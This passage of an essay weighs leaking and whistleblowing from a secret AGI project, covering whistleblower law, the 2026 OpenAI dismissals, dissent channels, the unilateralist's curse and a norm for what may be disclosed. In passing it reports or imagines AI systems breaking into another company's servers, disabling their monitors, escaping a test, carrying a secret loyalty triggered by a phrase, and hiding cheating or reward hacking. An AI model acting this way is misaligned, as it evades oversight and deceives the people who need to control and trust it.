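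A whistleblower act of this kind protects people from retaliation by their employers but doesn't change who may receive a secret, so a cleared engineer would be protected only when reporting to someone with clearance. That protection would still be useful at a company taking informal orders from the state, where the staff are not government employees and may not count as contractors. But if the engineer sued over being fired, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court and can end the case.

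Congress was moving slowly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how people use these routes. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the nonprofit Government Accountability Project and the other by Wikipedia. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. Intelligence was the most common industry, with a fifth of the cases, and the NSA appears three times.

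Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases. The figure is a range because the facts of some cases are unclear. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% of the whistleblowers. The share of reports that went to someone outside the organization rose from half of first reports to at least 83% of last reports.

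That shift outward suggests that many people tried their own organization first and gave up on it. They didn't necessarily leak, because an outside party can also be a regulator, a court or a legislator. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblowers had doubted, even before they reported anything, that anyone would act on what they said.

These numbers probably make internal channels look worse than they are. An engineer whose manager quickly fixes the problem doesn't become famous, so the lists leave out the cases where internal reporting worked best. They also leave out people who reported a wrong without effect and those who never spoke up. Beri and Baker acknowledge both gaps, but point out that an earlier study of whistleblowers, which didn't rely on famous cases, also found people moving toward outside recipients at each step. The sample is also small. If 17 of 30 people suffered retaliation,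 the true rate among listed whistleblowers could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

The finding about duration matters most for AGI. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it lasted a median of three years. That includes time before anyone noticed, so it doesn't measure how long a complaint takes. But most of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, which suggests that it often continued well after someone had objected.

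If a project replaced its main system every six months, an investigator who took a year to confirm the engineer's reports would be confirming a fault in a system that was no longer in use. By then, a successor with the same fault or a worse one might be doing most of the project's research. The statutory three weeks would be quick enough for some decisions, but not for a launch planned for the following week.

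### Three dismissals at OpenAI

It can be hard to tell a reprisal from ordinary discipline, as a recent dispute at OpenAI shows. On October 1, 2026, the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

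Two of the three fired employees had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examine its records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. Both accounts appear in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

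OpenAI dismissed Wang for reading an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, that she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it. They say she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, and say that Balesni removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed.

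OpenAI denies that it punished the three researchers for their views. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with the outside evaluators. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

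The company's critics find this hard to believe. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that companies can't be left to supervise themselves. It points out that two days before news of the dismissals, OpenAI had signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, so someone could have broken a policy while doing what managers had encouraged. The theory that OpenAI purged people close to outside evaluators fits Wang's dismissal less well than the other two dismissals.

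Korbak and colleagues fear that staff who don't know what they are allowed to discuss will stop talking to outside experts. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Clearer law might not have helped much. SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and to people inside a company, so it may not cover a conversation with a nonprofit evaluator.

In a classified project, the public would probably have heard neither side. The agency could withdraw an engineer's clearance for mishandling information, classify its reasons, and treat an open letter like the researchers' as another offense.

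Resigning in protest would be less effective from a classified project too. In early September Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of gambling with people's lives. By the end of the month, the heads of both companies had pledged to slow down and OpenAI had paused training its most capable models, Lau and colleagues report. Coxon's resignation can't account for all of this, because the companies were also disclosing a series of break-ins by their AI agents. A cleared engineer could resign too, but would have to submit any article about the work to government reviewers, who might remove almost everything except the fact of the resignation.

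### A channel with the power to pause

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a faster route within the project itself. The project's technical staff, including contractors, could use a dissent channel to formally challenge decisions they think unsafe. The channel would have to resolve objections, whereas some agencies' channels only make sure that leaders hear them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to resolve disagreements among its engineers about reactor safety this way. There, a panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command and with the right technical knowledge, reviews the case, and the objector can appeal. A surrogate can argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, although colleagues in a small compartment might guess who it was.

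Agencies have occasionally retaliated against people who used such channels, despite rules against it, and the Office of Special Counsel calls the legal protection for using them "untested". Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to name dissent channels in the whistleblower statutes for both employees and contractors. She also suggests replacing the "substantial and specific danger" standard with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

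The engineer would easily pass that test, without having to prove when or how the system might escape. The analyst from the earlier example, who thinks the whole project is moving too fast, might pass it too. A test this easy to pass would be a serious defect in a law that excused leaks to newspapers. It is a small defect here because the protected disclosure stays among people with clearance, so a mistaken report takes up a few days of the panel's time and reveals nothing to rivals.

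She proposes that any member of the technical staff be able to halt a training run in an emergency by going to a designated colleague. The person who called the halt might have an hour to justify it in writing to the project's internal auditors and risk monitors, and a longer halt would need approval from more senior people. The project's board would make the final decision. Staff could abuse this power to sabotage the project, which is one reason for requiring approval so soon. She cites the US government's system for urgent intelligence as a model for getting warnings to senior leaders. That system cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year, around 1960.

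If the engineer could have paused the project for a day and put both reports before an independent board, a leak might have added only risk. But the pause and the board are still only proposals, and a government in a hurry could leave them out. Staff would also need to believe that the board could really say no. If it approved every launch over the safety team's objections, staff would be just as likely to go to the press as if there were no board.

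### When the wrongdoers are at the top

Authorized channels work best for complaints about middle managers. If a manager hid a test result, an inspector general can investigate, and the project's director has good reason to want the truth. A complaint about the director has to go to the agency's leadership or Congress, and a complaint about the agency head by law still goes through the agency head's own office.

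On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint through the authorized channel that President Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it 14 days later to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers decided that the complaint was not an urgent concern because it didn't involve an intelligence activity. He did not send it to Congress by the seven-day deadline.

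On September 9 Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, but not what it contained. Newspapers soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that it concerned Trump and Ukraine. The committees received the complaint on September 25, 44 days after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump that December, the Senate acquitted him, and he dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

The officer's complaint reached Congress without anyone publishing a technical or military secret. But it might have stayed in Maguire's office if Atkinson had been more timid or the press had heard nothing. Congress has since changed the law so that the inspector general decides what is urgent, so a director would find it harder to justify withholding a similar complaint.

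That makes the inspector general's independence more important, and that independence has weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials who had sued. Extreme secrecy can also delay a complaint. In May 2025 an intelligence official filed one about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Senior members of Congress didn't see it until February 2026, after months of argument over how to share something so highly classified. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless and denied causing the delay.

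Hastings-Woodhouse's board would help less against a power grab than against a reckless launch. She puts the dangers of concentrated power outside the scope of her proposal, though she wants the project to have a response plan for an internal power grab. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe but would have no say in how it was used. A system that obeyed the president perfectly, including an order to spy on the opposition, might pass every check. If a system were secretly loyal to someone, the board could act on that fault, but only if somebody discovered it and the person the system served had not chosen the board's members.

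If the president were part of the plot, the remaining lawful channels would be Congress and the courts. An engineer with proof could still do a lot of good there, especially by reaching committee members of both parties before the plotters were ready. But if the president's party controlled the committees and preferred not to know, a complaint would mainly warn the plotters.

A leak would then have a clear advantage over the authorized channels, but it might not need to include the evidence itself. In 2019, newspapers helped by reporting that a complaint existed, who it was about and who was holding it back. A leak about an AGI project could be just as brief.

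## Weighing a single leak and a general practice of leaking

An insider who has tried the lawful routes, or has good reason to think they would fail, still has to judge whether a leak would do more good than harm. A simple inequality covers most of what matters. A leak does net good if

qB > rH + R

Here B is the loss the world avoids if someone corrects the wrong, and q is how much the leak raises the chance of correction above that of the best lawful route. H is the loss if someone misuses the leaked material, and r is how much the leak raises the chance of misuse. R is the loss from the reaction to the leak, for example if the director launches early or a frightened rival starts a crash program.

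These numbers are only illustrative. Let B be 100 and H be 1,000, so that misuse would be ten times as bad as the wrong itself. Let q be 0.05 and R be 2. The insider could leak a memo showing that the director overruled a safety warning, which would help an attacker very little (r = 0.001), or the system's weights (r = 0.3).

| | Decision memo | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit (qB) | 5 | 5 |
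| Expected harm from misuse (rH) | 1 | 300 |
| Cost of the reaction (R) | 2 | 2 |
| Net value | +2 | −297 |

A leak breaks even when r, the added chance of misuse, is 0.003, because 0.003 × 1,000 + 2 = 5. On these numbers, leaking material with a higher r would do more harm than good, however good the leaker's motives are.

Showing that a leak would probably do more good than harm is not enough to justify it. Boot and Delmas would still ask whether the public had a claim to the information and whether the insider had tried the lawful routes. But if the leak would clearly do more harm than good, that should stop anyone who cares about the consequences.

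### Which numbers change the answer

Hardly anything would justify leaking the weights. Even if the leak were certain to correct the wrong and no lawful route could, the benefit would be 100 and the harm 302. For the leak to do more good than harm, the added chance of misuse would have to be a hundred times smaller, which might be true if everyone likely to misuse the system already had a copy.

The result for the memo is much less secure. With the other numbers unchanged, it turns negative if q falls below 0.03, B falls below 60, R rises above 4, or H rises above 3,000. Two sensible people who had read the same memo could easily give estimates that differ by that much.

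The value of q can also change within weeks. In the earlier example, q was 0.09, the gap between the leak's 24% chance of stopping the launch and the complaint's 15%. If the committee has already heard the complaint and done nothing, and no other lawful route remains, the only alternative to leaking is silence, and q could be as high as 0.24. It is probably lower, because the committee's inaction suggests that others in power might not act on a leak either.

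A best guess can mislead when the insider is very unsure of it. If r for the memo is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01, its average is 0.0037, and the memo's net value drops from +2 to −0.7. An official could fairly cite this as a reason for caution. But the insider may be just as unsure about q. If q is equally likely to be 0.005, 0.05 or 0.5, its average is 0.185, and the memo's net value is +12.8 even with the higher average for r.

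The risk of catastrophe can also be used to argue for or against a leak. An official may say that even a tiny chance of misuse is too much if misuse could kill millions of people, while an insider may say that even a tiny chance of stopping the launch is enough if the launch could kill millions. Each argument leaves out one of the two disasters. If both would be equally bad, say a million units each, leaking the memo has an expected benefit of 50,000 and an expected harm from misuse of 1,000. For the weights, the expected harm is 300,000. Raising the stakes of both disasters equally therefore strengthens the case for leaking the memo and the case against leaking the weights.

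The reaction could also be catastrophic. If the leak alarmed the director into rushing the launch, and that added five percentage points to the chance of disaster, R would be 50,000 and leaking the memo would do slightly more harm than good. R is the number a would-be leaker is most likely to underestimate, because it depends on how powerful people behave when they are embarrassed and afraid.

### Fifty people who could each leak

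These sums consider only one potential leaker, but dozens of people in a large project may hold the same document. Each will estimate the effects of a leak differently, and it takes only one to publish. When many people can each take an action alone, whether it happens tends to depend on whoever most overestimates its benefits. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that it leads to too many harmful actions even when everyone wants only the common good.

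If 50 insiders each have a 2% chance of wrongly judging a leak to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 5 insiders it would be about 10%, and with 200 about 98%.

In the model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 2% chance of misjudgment means the leak's true value is about two standard deviations of the error below zero. The average of the 50 estimates would almost certainly be negative, but a single positive estimate is enough for someone to leak. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

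Secrets about dangerous technology have often depended on the judgment of one person or team. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. More recently, one team synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) point out in *It Only Takes One* that other researchers might have held back out of concern for biosecurity, but one team's decision settled the matter for all of them.

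The unilateralist's curse works in the other direction when any one person can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council, and official secrecy can work the same way. If five offices must all approve the release of a harmless document, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting, the document has a 67% chance of staying secret. An insider who knows this may reasonably doubt that a document was kept secret because most officials thought it dangerous.

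### Deferring to colleagues

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. Ideally they would pool their evidence and talk. If they can't, each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, and act only if it still looks good. In one version of the model, a person who is one of two able to act should do so only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 times the typical error. With four such people, the benefit should exceed the full typical error. An insider whose estimates are usually off by about 5 points, and who has three colleagues with the same memo, should therefore leak it only if its estimated net value is at least +5, and the estimate for this memo is only +2.

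Insiders can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might follow existing law, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority of those able to act would agree. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen person decide, such as the tallest, would remove the bias, because one person's errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold. The engineer could defer to the group by asking how colleagues who had read both safety reports would vote on leaking them, and staying quiet if most would vote no.

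The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out what insiders would do if they were perfectly rational but couldn't communicate. An insider's choice matters only if nobody else leaks. If the others all act on their own opinions, their silence means they think the leak is harmful, which should outweigh one favorable opinion. But if everyone reasons this way and keeps quiet, silence no longer reveals what anyone thinks, and each insider has reason to trust their own opinion again. In the stable outcome, insiders who favor the leak go ahead only some of the time, at random.

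Suppose 15 insiders are each right 75% of the time about whether a leak would do good, the odds beforehand are even, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. If they all act on their own opinions, a harmful leak has about a 99% chance of happening. If they are all perfectly rational, that chance falls to about 43%, but a beneficial leak then fails to happen about 18% of the time. A majority vote would go wrong less than 2% of the time, whether the leak would be harmful or beneficial. The rational strategy requires insiders to leak at random in just the right proportion, which real people are unlikely to do, so in practice a group does much better when its members can compare opinions.

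A leaker's mistake also does less damage if someone else can still catch it. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that many institutions already control the curse. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials will look for them. A careful editor can refuse to publish a leaked document, although a leaker who tries one newspaper after another will probably find one that accepts it. If the leaker has already put an archive on the internet, no editor can prevent its publication. Armstrong thinks that the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three groups.

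### Fear, shared mistakes and silent colleagues

Fear already stops many people from leaking, including people who would be right to leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that punishment, loyalty and the habit of conforming hold back far more good actions than bad ones, so a further rule in favor of conformity would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if other pressures strongly discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the number of such actions closer to the ideal. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that removing the curse while those pressures remain could make things worse.

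Employers punished more than half of the well-known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, so retaliation is common enough to matter. How much good retaliation prevents depends on how many people know the secret. In the table below, each insider has a 2% chance of wrongly favoring a harmful leak and a 60% chance of rightly favoring a beneficial one. The table shows results both if punishment deters nobody and if it deters nine in ten of those who would otherwise leak.

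| Insiders who know | Deterred | Harmful leak happens | Beneficial leak happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Nobody | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | Nine in ten | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | Nobody | 10% | 99% |
| 5 | Nine in ten | 1% | 27% |

Deterrence does a lot of good and little harm with 50 insiders, because someone will probably still expose a serious wrong, but with 5 insiders it suppresses nearly three quarters of the beneficial leaks, and the curse isn't a large danger even without it. A classified AGI project would keep its worst secrets in its smallest compartments, so fear would do the most harm where exposure mattered most. The table also assumes that fear affects good and bad leakers equally. If reckless people worry less about prison, deterrence looks worse in every row.

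The 64% figure also depends on the insiders making their mistakes independently. People who have read the same briefings and trained at the same few laboratories may all make the same mistake. If all 50 judged every leak identically, the chance of a mistaken leak would be just 2%. But their agreement would then be no better evidence than one person's opinion, so an insider would gain little by deferring to them. A comment under the essay on the curse's benefits makes a similar point about followers of a guru, whose shared opinion is evidence of little more than what the guru thinks. Shared mistakes therefore weaken both the worry about lone leakers and the case for the proposed remedy.

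Deference is even less useful when colleagues can't talk freely. Compartments may prevent the engineer from asking most of them, and the rest may not dare to answer. An insider who has to imagine how colleagues would vote will probably overestimate how many would agree, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Silence is also hard to interpret. If a dozen colleagues have read the reports and none has gone to the press, they may think a leak would do harm, or they may be afraid of losing the income their families depend on. The engineer can learn more from what they did when objecting was safe. Colleagues who signed an internal warning and then kept quiet are probably afraid, while those who read the warning and refused to sign may have a good reason.

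The group may also have the wrong members. Most people cleared to read the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg's leak. The people most likely to favor it, including the American public and foreign opponents of the war, had no access to the papers and so no vote. Another comment under the essay notes that many of the cleared officials had taken part in what the papers exposed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that their principle might not rule out Ellsberg's leak if outsiders' votes counted. That seems right, but it gives a lone insider a lot of freedom to justify a leak, because almost anyone can imagine a public that agrees with them.

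It is more reliable to defer only on questions the group is well placed to answer. If several colleagues think a paragraph would help a rival build the system, the engineer should leave it out, because they know the technology. Even one such warning may be enough reason to cut it. But the director's staff are poor judges of whether the public should know what the director did. In a plot to seize power, deference would help the plotters stay together. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a cartel of mafia bosses, where society is better off if each boss is ready to leave it.

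### A pledge to leak

One insider can decide whether to leak one document, but if many insiders are known to be willing to leak, every project will plan for leaks. In *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, Fox proposed using this effect. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", or AI whose goals would harm people.) Fox thought the American defense and intelligence agencies were leading candidates to build AGI, and expected them to ignore or suppress staff who warned about the danger. Fox therefore suggested that AGI researchers sign a pledge, before any such project began, to fight unsafe development through internal channels, with outside allies, or "even by revealing the risks to the public".

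Fox expected the main benefit to come from leaders' fear of leaks rather than from the leaks themselves. The leaders of a secret project would know that many of the best researchers had signed the pledge, or might have signed it privately. They would slow the project down by vetting people for longer, rejecting good candidates, and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opened a sensitive file. Fox assumed that only a handful of people were capable of building AGI, so the leaders would have trouble replacing those they couldn't trust.

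Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, made a similar argument in 2006. In a text quoted by History of Information, he wrote that leaks make the leaders of secretive or unjust organizations so afraid that they communicate less, which he called a "secrecy tax", and that the organization then thinks less well. The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that such leaders would just stop writing things down. Carpenter argued that governments have organized atrocities without leaving written records, so fear of leaks may do the most damage to the parts of a state that are willing to document what they do.

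If the leaders of an AGI project expected leaks, they could avoid keeping some records, but not all. Engineers need written test results to improve a system, but a director can overrule a warning in conversation. Evidence that a system had failed a test would therefore probably survive, but evidence of who knew about the failure and ignored it might not.

One commenter replying to Fox expected that some researchers would refuse the pledge, that the government would prefer to hire them, and that fewer people on the project would then care about safety. Another thought agencies would be the pledge's biggest supporters, since it would give them a list of people to avoid. The loss could be serious even if the project rejected only some of the candidates who worried about safety. If 30% of recruits would speak up about a safety failure, a test team of five has an 83% chance of including at least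 one of them. If screening cuts the share to 10%, the chance falls to 41%.

Fox answered that a shared norm could work where a formal list would not, because leaders could not easily exclude a view that most of the field held. This argument was more plausible in 2013, when the field was small. It also depends on the project needing those researchers, and a project that automates its research needs fewer of them every year.

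Rivalry between countries is another problem. A commenter pointed out that a country whose leaders trusted their staff would overtake one whose leaders didn't, which would give the slower country's researchers an excuse to set their scruples aside. Fox's own post quotes a similar warning from the philosopher David Chalmers, who found that cadets and staff at West Point did not expect the US military to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Others in the discussion thought that a leak would make a government speed up its project and hide it better, and that leakers would harm careful projects too. Fox answered the last objection by saying that people should expose only unsafe projects, but insiders will often disagree about which those are.

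The pledge slows a project down only if leaders believe that the signers would leak. Signers who applied the test for a single leak would stay quiet whenever leaking would do more harm than good, and leaders who knew this would have less to fear. A promise to leak regardless would worry leaders more, but keeping it would sometimes require the signers to do harm.

### The NSA after Snowden

Fox cited the NSA's reaction to Edward Snowden's leaks, and the agency's later history is some of the best available evidence about how fear of leaks affects a secret organization. *Protecting Against Leakers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes the NSA director's announcement that two people would always work together when administering highly classified computers. But the NSA tightened security less than Fox expected. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the agency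 had not meaningfully reduced the number of people who could download and transfer top secret data, or the number with privileged access to its most sensitive systems. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes coverage reporting that the agency no longer had the spreadsheet of privileged users it had kept when the leaks began.

Current and former NSA employees said that new limits on access had made their work harder and that the hunt for leakers had created an atmosphere of suspicion, according to the Virginia Gazette's *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization* (2018). The agency had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015. One former official said that some groups had lost almost half their staff, and that the NSA had cut or slowed projects to make intelligence collection more effective.

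That looks like the delay Fox wanted, but leaks were only one cause. Staff also complained about pay, promotions and a reorganization, and technology companies were offering far more money. The agency said it was losing 5.6% of its scientists, engineers and mathematicians a year, a low rate by the technology industry's standards. In *NSA Morale* (January 2018), Schneier judged that the Shadow Brokers' release of hacking tools had hurt morale and operations much more than Snowden had. If so, much of the disruption followed a leak with no evident public-interest purpose, and is weak evidence of how much disruption conscientious whistleblowers would cause.

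Some evidence also supports the worry about who stays. GBH's *After Snowden, the NSA Faces Recruitment Challenge* (2015) describes a computer science student who had expected to work for the NSA but decided against it, partly on moral grounds, after learning of Snowden's revelations. An NSA official who visited campuses had met other students with doubts, and some who were keener to join because of the leaks. The agency needed 1,600 recruits that year and said it was finding them. Critics of Fox's pledge expected projects to screen out people with moral doubts, but here such people ruled themselves out. If enthusiasts take their places, an organization can fill every job and still lose the employees most likely to object.

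To decide between Fox and the critics, researchers would need records from before and after a leak, ideally from two similar projects, only one of which had a leak. If Fox is right, the project with the leak should take longer over comparable work while its staff keep raising objections. If the critics are right, it should reject more applicants who have publicly worried about safety, and formal objections per engineer should fall even though its systems are no safer. If Carpenter is right, written warnings should become rarer even when staff say in confidential interviews that they are as worried as before. Researchers would also need to know whether a less careful rival had gained ground in the meantime, because then even a real delay might have made nobody safer.

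A state would classify most of those records. AI companies are easier to study, and they have also had leaks, dismissals and protest resignations. Outside evaluators could check, for example, whether OpenAI's staff contacted them less often after the company dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

### What leaders would have reason to fear

The effects of expecting leaks also depend on what leaders expect to be leaked. In the worked example, a mistaken leak that corrects nothing does a harm of 3 if it is the memo and 302 if it is the weights. With 50 insiders and a 64% chance that one of them makes the mistake, the expected harm is about 2 for the memo and 193 for the weights. Punishment that deterred nine in ten leakers would cut the figure for the weights to about 29. If all insiders followed a norm that they may leak evidence of decisions but never weights, the expected harm would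 fall to about 2 without deterring anyone. The norm would need no change in the law, so someone who agrees with Sagar that leaks should stay illegal could still welcome it.

Such a norm would also give leaders better incentives than Fox's pledge. A director who fears losing the weights has reason to distrust everyone with access to them, and behaving well doesn't remove the danger, because a spy would steal them anyway. If the only fear is that an overruled warning will be exposed, the director can take the warning seriously or tell the legislative committee before a newspaper does. Some directors would instead tell their staff to stop putting warnings in writing. A project could make that harder by requiring a signed safety report before every launch and sending the committee a copy.

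## What separates governance information from technical information

A norm that lets insiders expose decisions but never weights doesn't settle whether they may leak many documents, because those documents mix governance and technical information. The safety engineer's reports, for example, record what the director knew but also describe how the system disabled its monitors. The full proposed norm is to expose decisions, warnings and abuses, but never weights, methods or details that someone could exploit. It applies to each sentence, number and image separately, not to whole documents.

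Much of what citizens would want to know is clearly governance information. Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project lists choices he expects the leaders of a secret project to face, such as whether the company's lawyers and publicists may use the AGI against its critics, whether anyone should track who uses it for what, and whose side it should take if the government and the company's leaders disagree. People could debate all of these without learning how to train an AI. Another choice on his list is whether to redesign the system so that people can monitor its thoughts, which would take time and money and make the system less capable. This one is harder to discuss safely, because nobody can explain it without saying something about how the system works.

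### Help, combination and proof

An item should not be made public if it would materially help someone build, steal or misuse the system. This rules out weights and training methods, but also some facts that look administrative. For example, a spy could use a list of the engineers who can open the weight files to decide whom to bribe. Such items can still go to investigators with clearance, but their value as evidence doesn't justify making them public.

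A harmless fact can also become useful when combined with others. The US government released photographs of the first nuclear explosion but kept its yield secret. The physicist G. I. Taylor worked out the yield from a picture. The federal judge Warren (1979) used this example in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, a ruling on a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The energy of such a blast is E ≈ ρR⁵/t², where ρ is the density of the air and R is the radius of the fireball t seconds after detonation. One picture shows a radius of about 140 meters at 0.025 seconds. With ρ = 1.2 kg/m³, that gives about 10¹⁴ joules, or 25 kilotons of TNT, which is close to modern estimates.

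Dates could reveal an AGI project's methods in the same way. Suppose outsiders estimate from satellite photos and power contracts that a project has 500,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If a leaked order then shows that a training run lasted 90 days, they can calculate that it used about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. A rival that needs 10²⁸ operations to match the system's test scores can infer that the project's methods are about six times as efficient as its own. An article could avoid this by reporting that the director started the run two days after a warning and omitting its end date.

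Finally, the insider should disclose an item only if the charge depends on it. If the charge is that the director overruled a warning, readers need the warning's conclusion and the director's reply, but not the appendix. The insider should leave out an item that doesn't help prove the charge, even if it looks safe, because the insider may have misjudged the danger and the public would gain nothing from the risk.

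### Eight invented disclosures

| Disclosure | Help to a builder, thief or attacker | Risk in combination | Needed as proof? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to launch without the safety board's vote | None | Low, if an editor removes technical dates | Yes | Clear: expose |
| The safety chief's warning and the director's refusal | None in the conclusion, perhaps some in the reasons | Low after editing | Yes | Clear: expose the conclusion and the reply |
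| A minister's order to make the system secretly obey the minister | None | Low | Yes | Clear: expose |
| A finding that the system can break into power stations | Little directly | Moderate | Only if officials hid or denied it | Contested |
| An account of a training mistake that taught the system to hide cheating | Little, if the account is general | Moderate | Yes, if managers concealed the mistake | Contested |
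| The data and code that created a secret loyalty | High | High | Often | Contested as proof, but never for publication |
| A full log of how the system escaped a test | High | High | Rarely | Clear: withhold |
| A training recipe | High | High | No | Clear: withhold |

The contested cases are difficult for different reasons.

### When the proof is technical

Auditors might need the data and code to confirm a secret loyalty, but publishing those files would show other people how to create one. Publishing even a small part of the evidence could be dangerous. If the system obeys the minister whenever it receives a certain phrase, publishing that phrase would let any researcher with access to the system test the accusation within minutes, but anyone else with access could use it to take command.

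The public case often needs less than this. The minister's written order is enough, because trying to train the loyalty into a model is an abuse even if the training fails. Newspapers could publish the order while auditors examined the files. Citizens would have to trust the auditors about whether the training worked, but they could judge the minister's conduct for themselves.

A project could make the auditors' work more reliable by giving the legislature a cryptographic hash of every file as it trained a system. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it, but any change to the file produces a different hash. If someone later alleged that the system had a secret loyalty, the auditors could check whether the project had handed over the original files. They still couldn't tell whether it had deposited a hash for every file.

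Sometimes the only evidence will be suspicious training data, not an order, and an honest engineer can't safely show that data to anyone outside. The norm would then leave the public with a weak accusation, and a guilty minister might escape exposure. This drawback would be greatest in a country whose auditors answered to the minister.

### When the public danger is also the strategic secret

Editors can often make a disclosure about a capability less useful to rivals by describing the capability less precisely. Suppose the law forbids launching any system that can attack essential services, and the director launches one. Editors can support the charge by reporting the finding that the system crossed the legal limit, without giving the type of power station, the time the attack took or the weakness the system used.

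If a minister has assured legislators that no such system exists, the capability is the evidence that the minister lied, so the article has to describe it more fully. Security researchers usually tell a program's maker about a flaw and allow time for repairs before publishing. An editor could partly solve the problem in the same way, by warning power companies first. But a system that can find many flaws may leave the companies with months of repairs, and any of them might leak the warning.

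Vaguer wording does not help when citizens and rivals both want to know the same fact. If the system now does most of the project's own research, that may be the most important thing for citizens to know, because it means human staff are losing their ability to check or refuse what the leaders want. It is also what a rival would most like to know. Kokotajlo would publish it, largely because he expects the main rival to find out anyway. An insider who isn't confident of that has to weigh the benefit to citizens against the help to rivals case by case, because the norm against publishing the method doesn't settle whether to publish the result.

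### When the failure is in the training

A safety failure may be something the engineers did during training, in which case describing the failure means describing part of the method. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes one such failure, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

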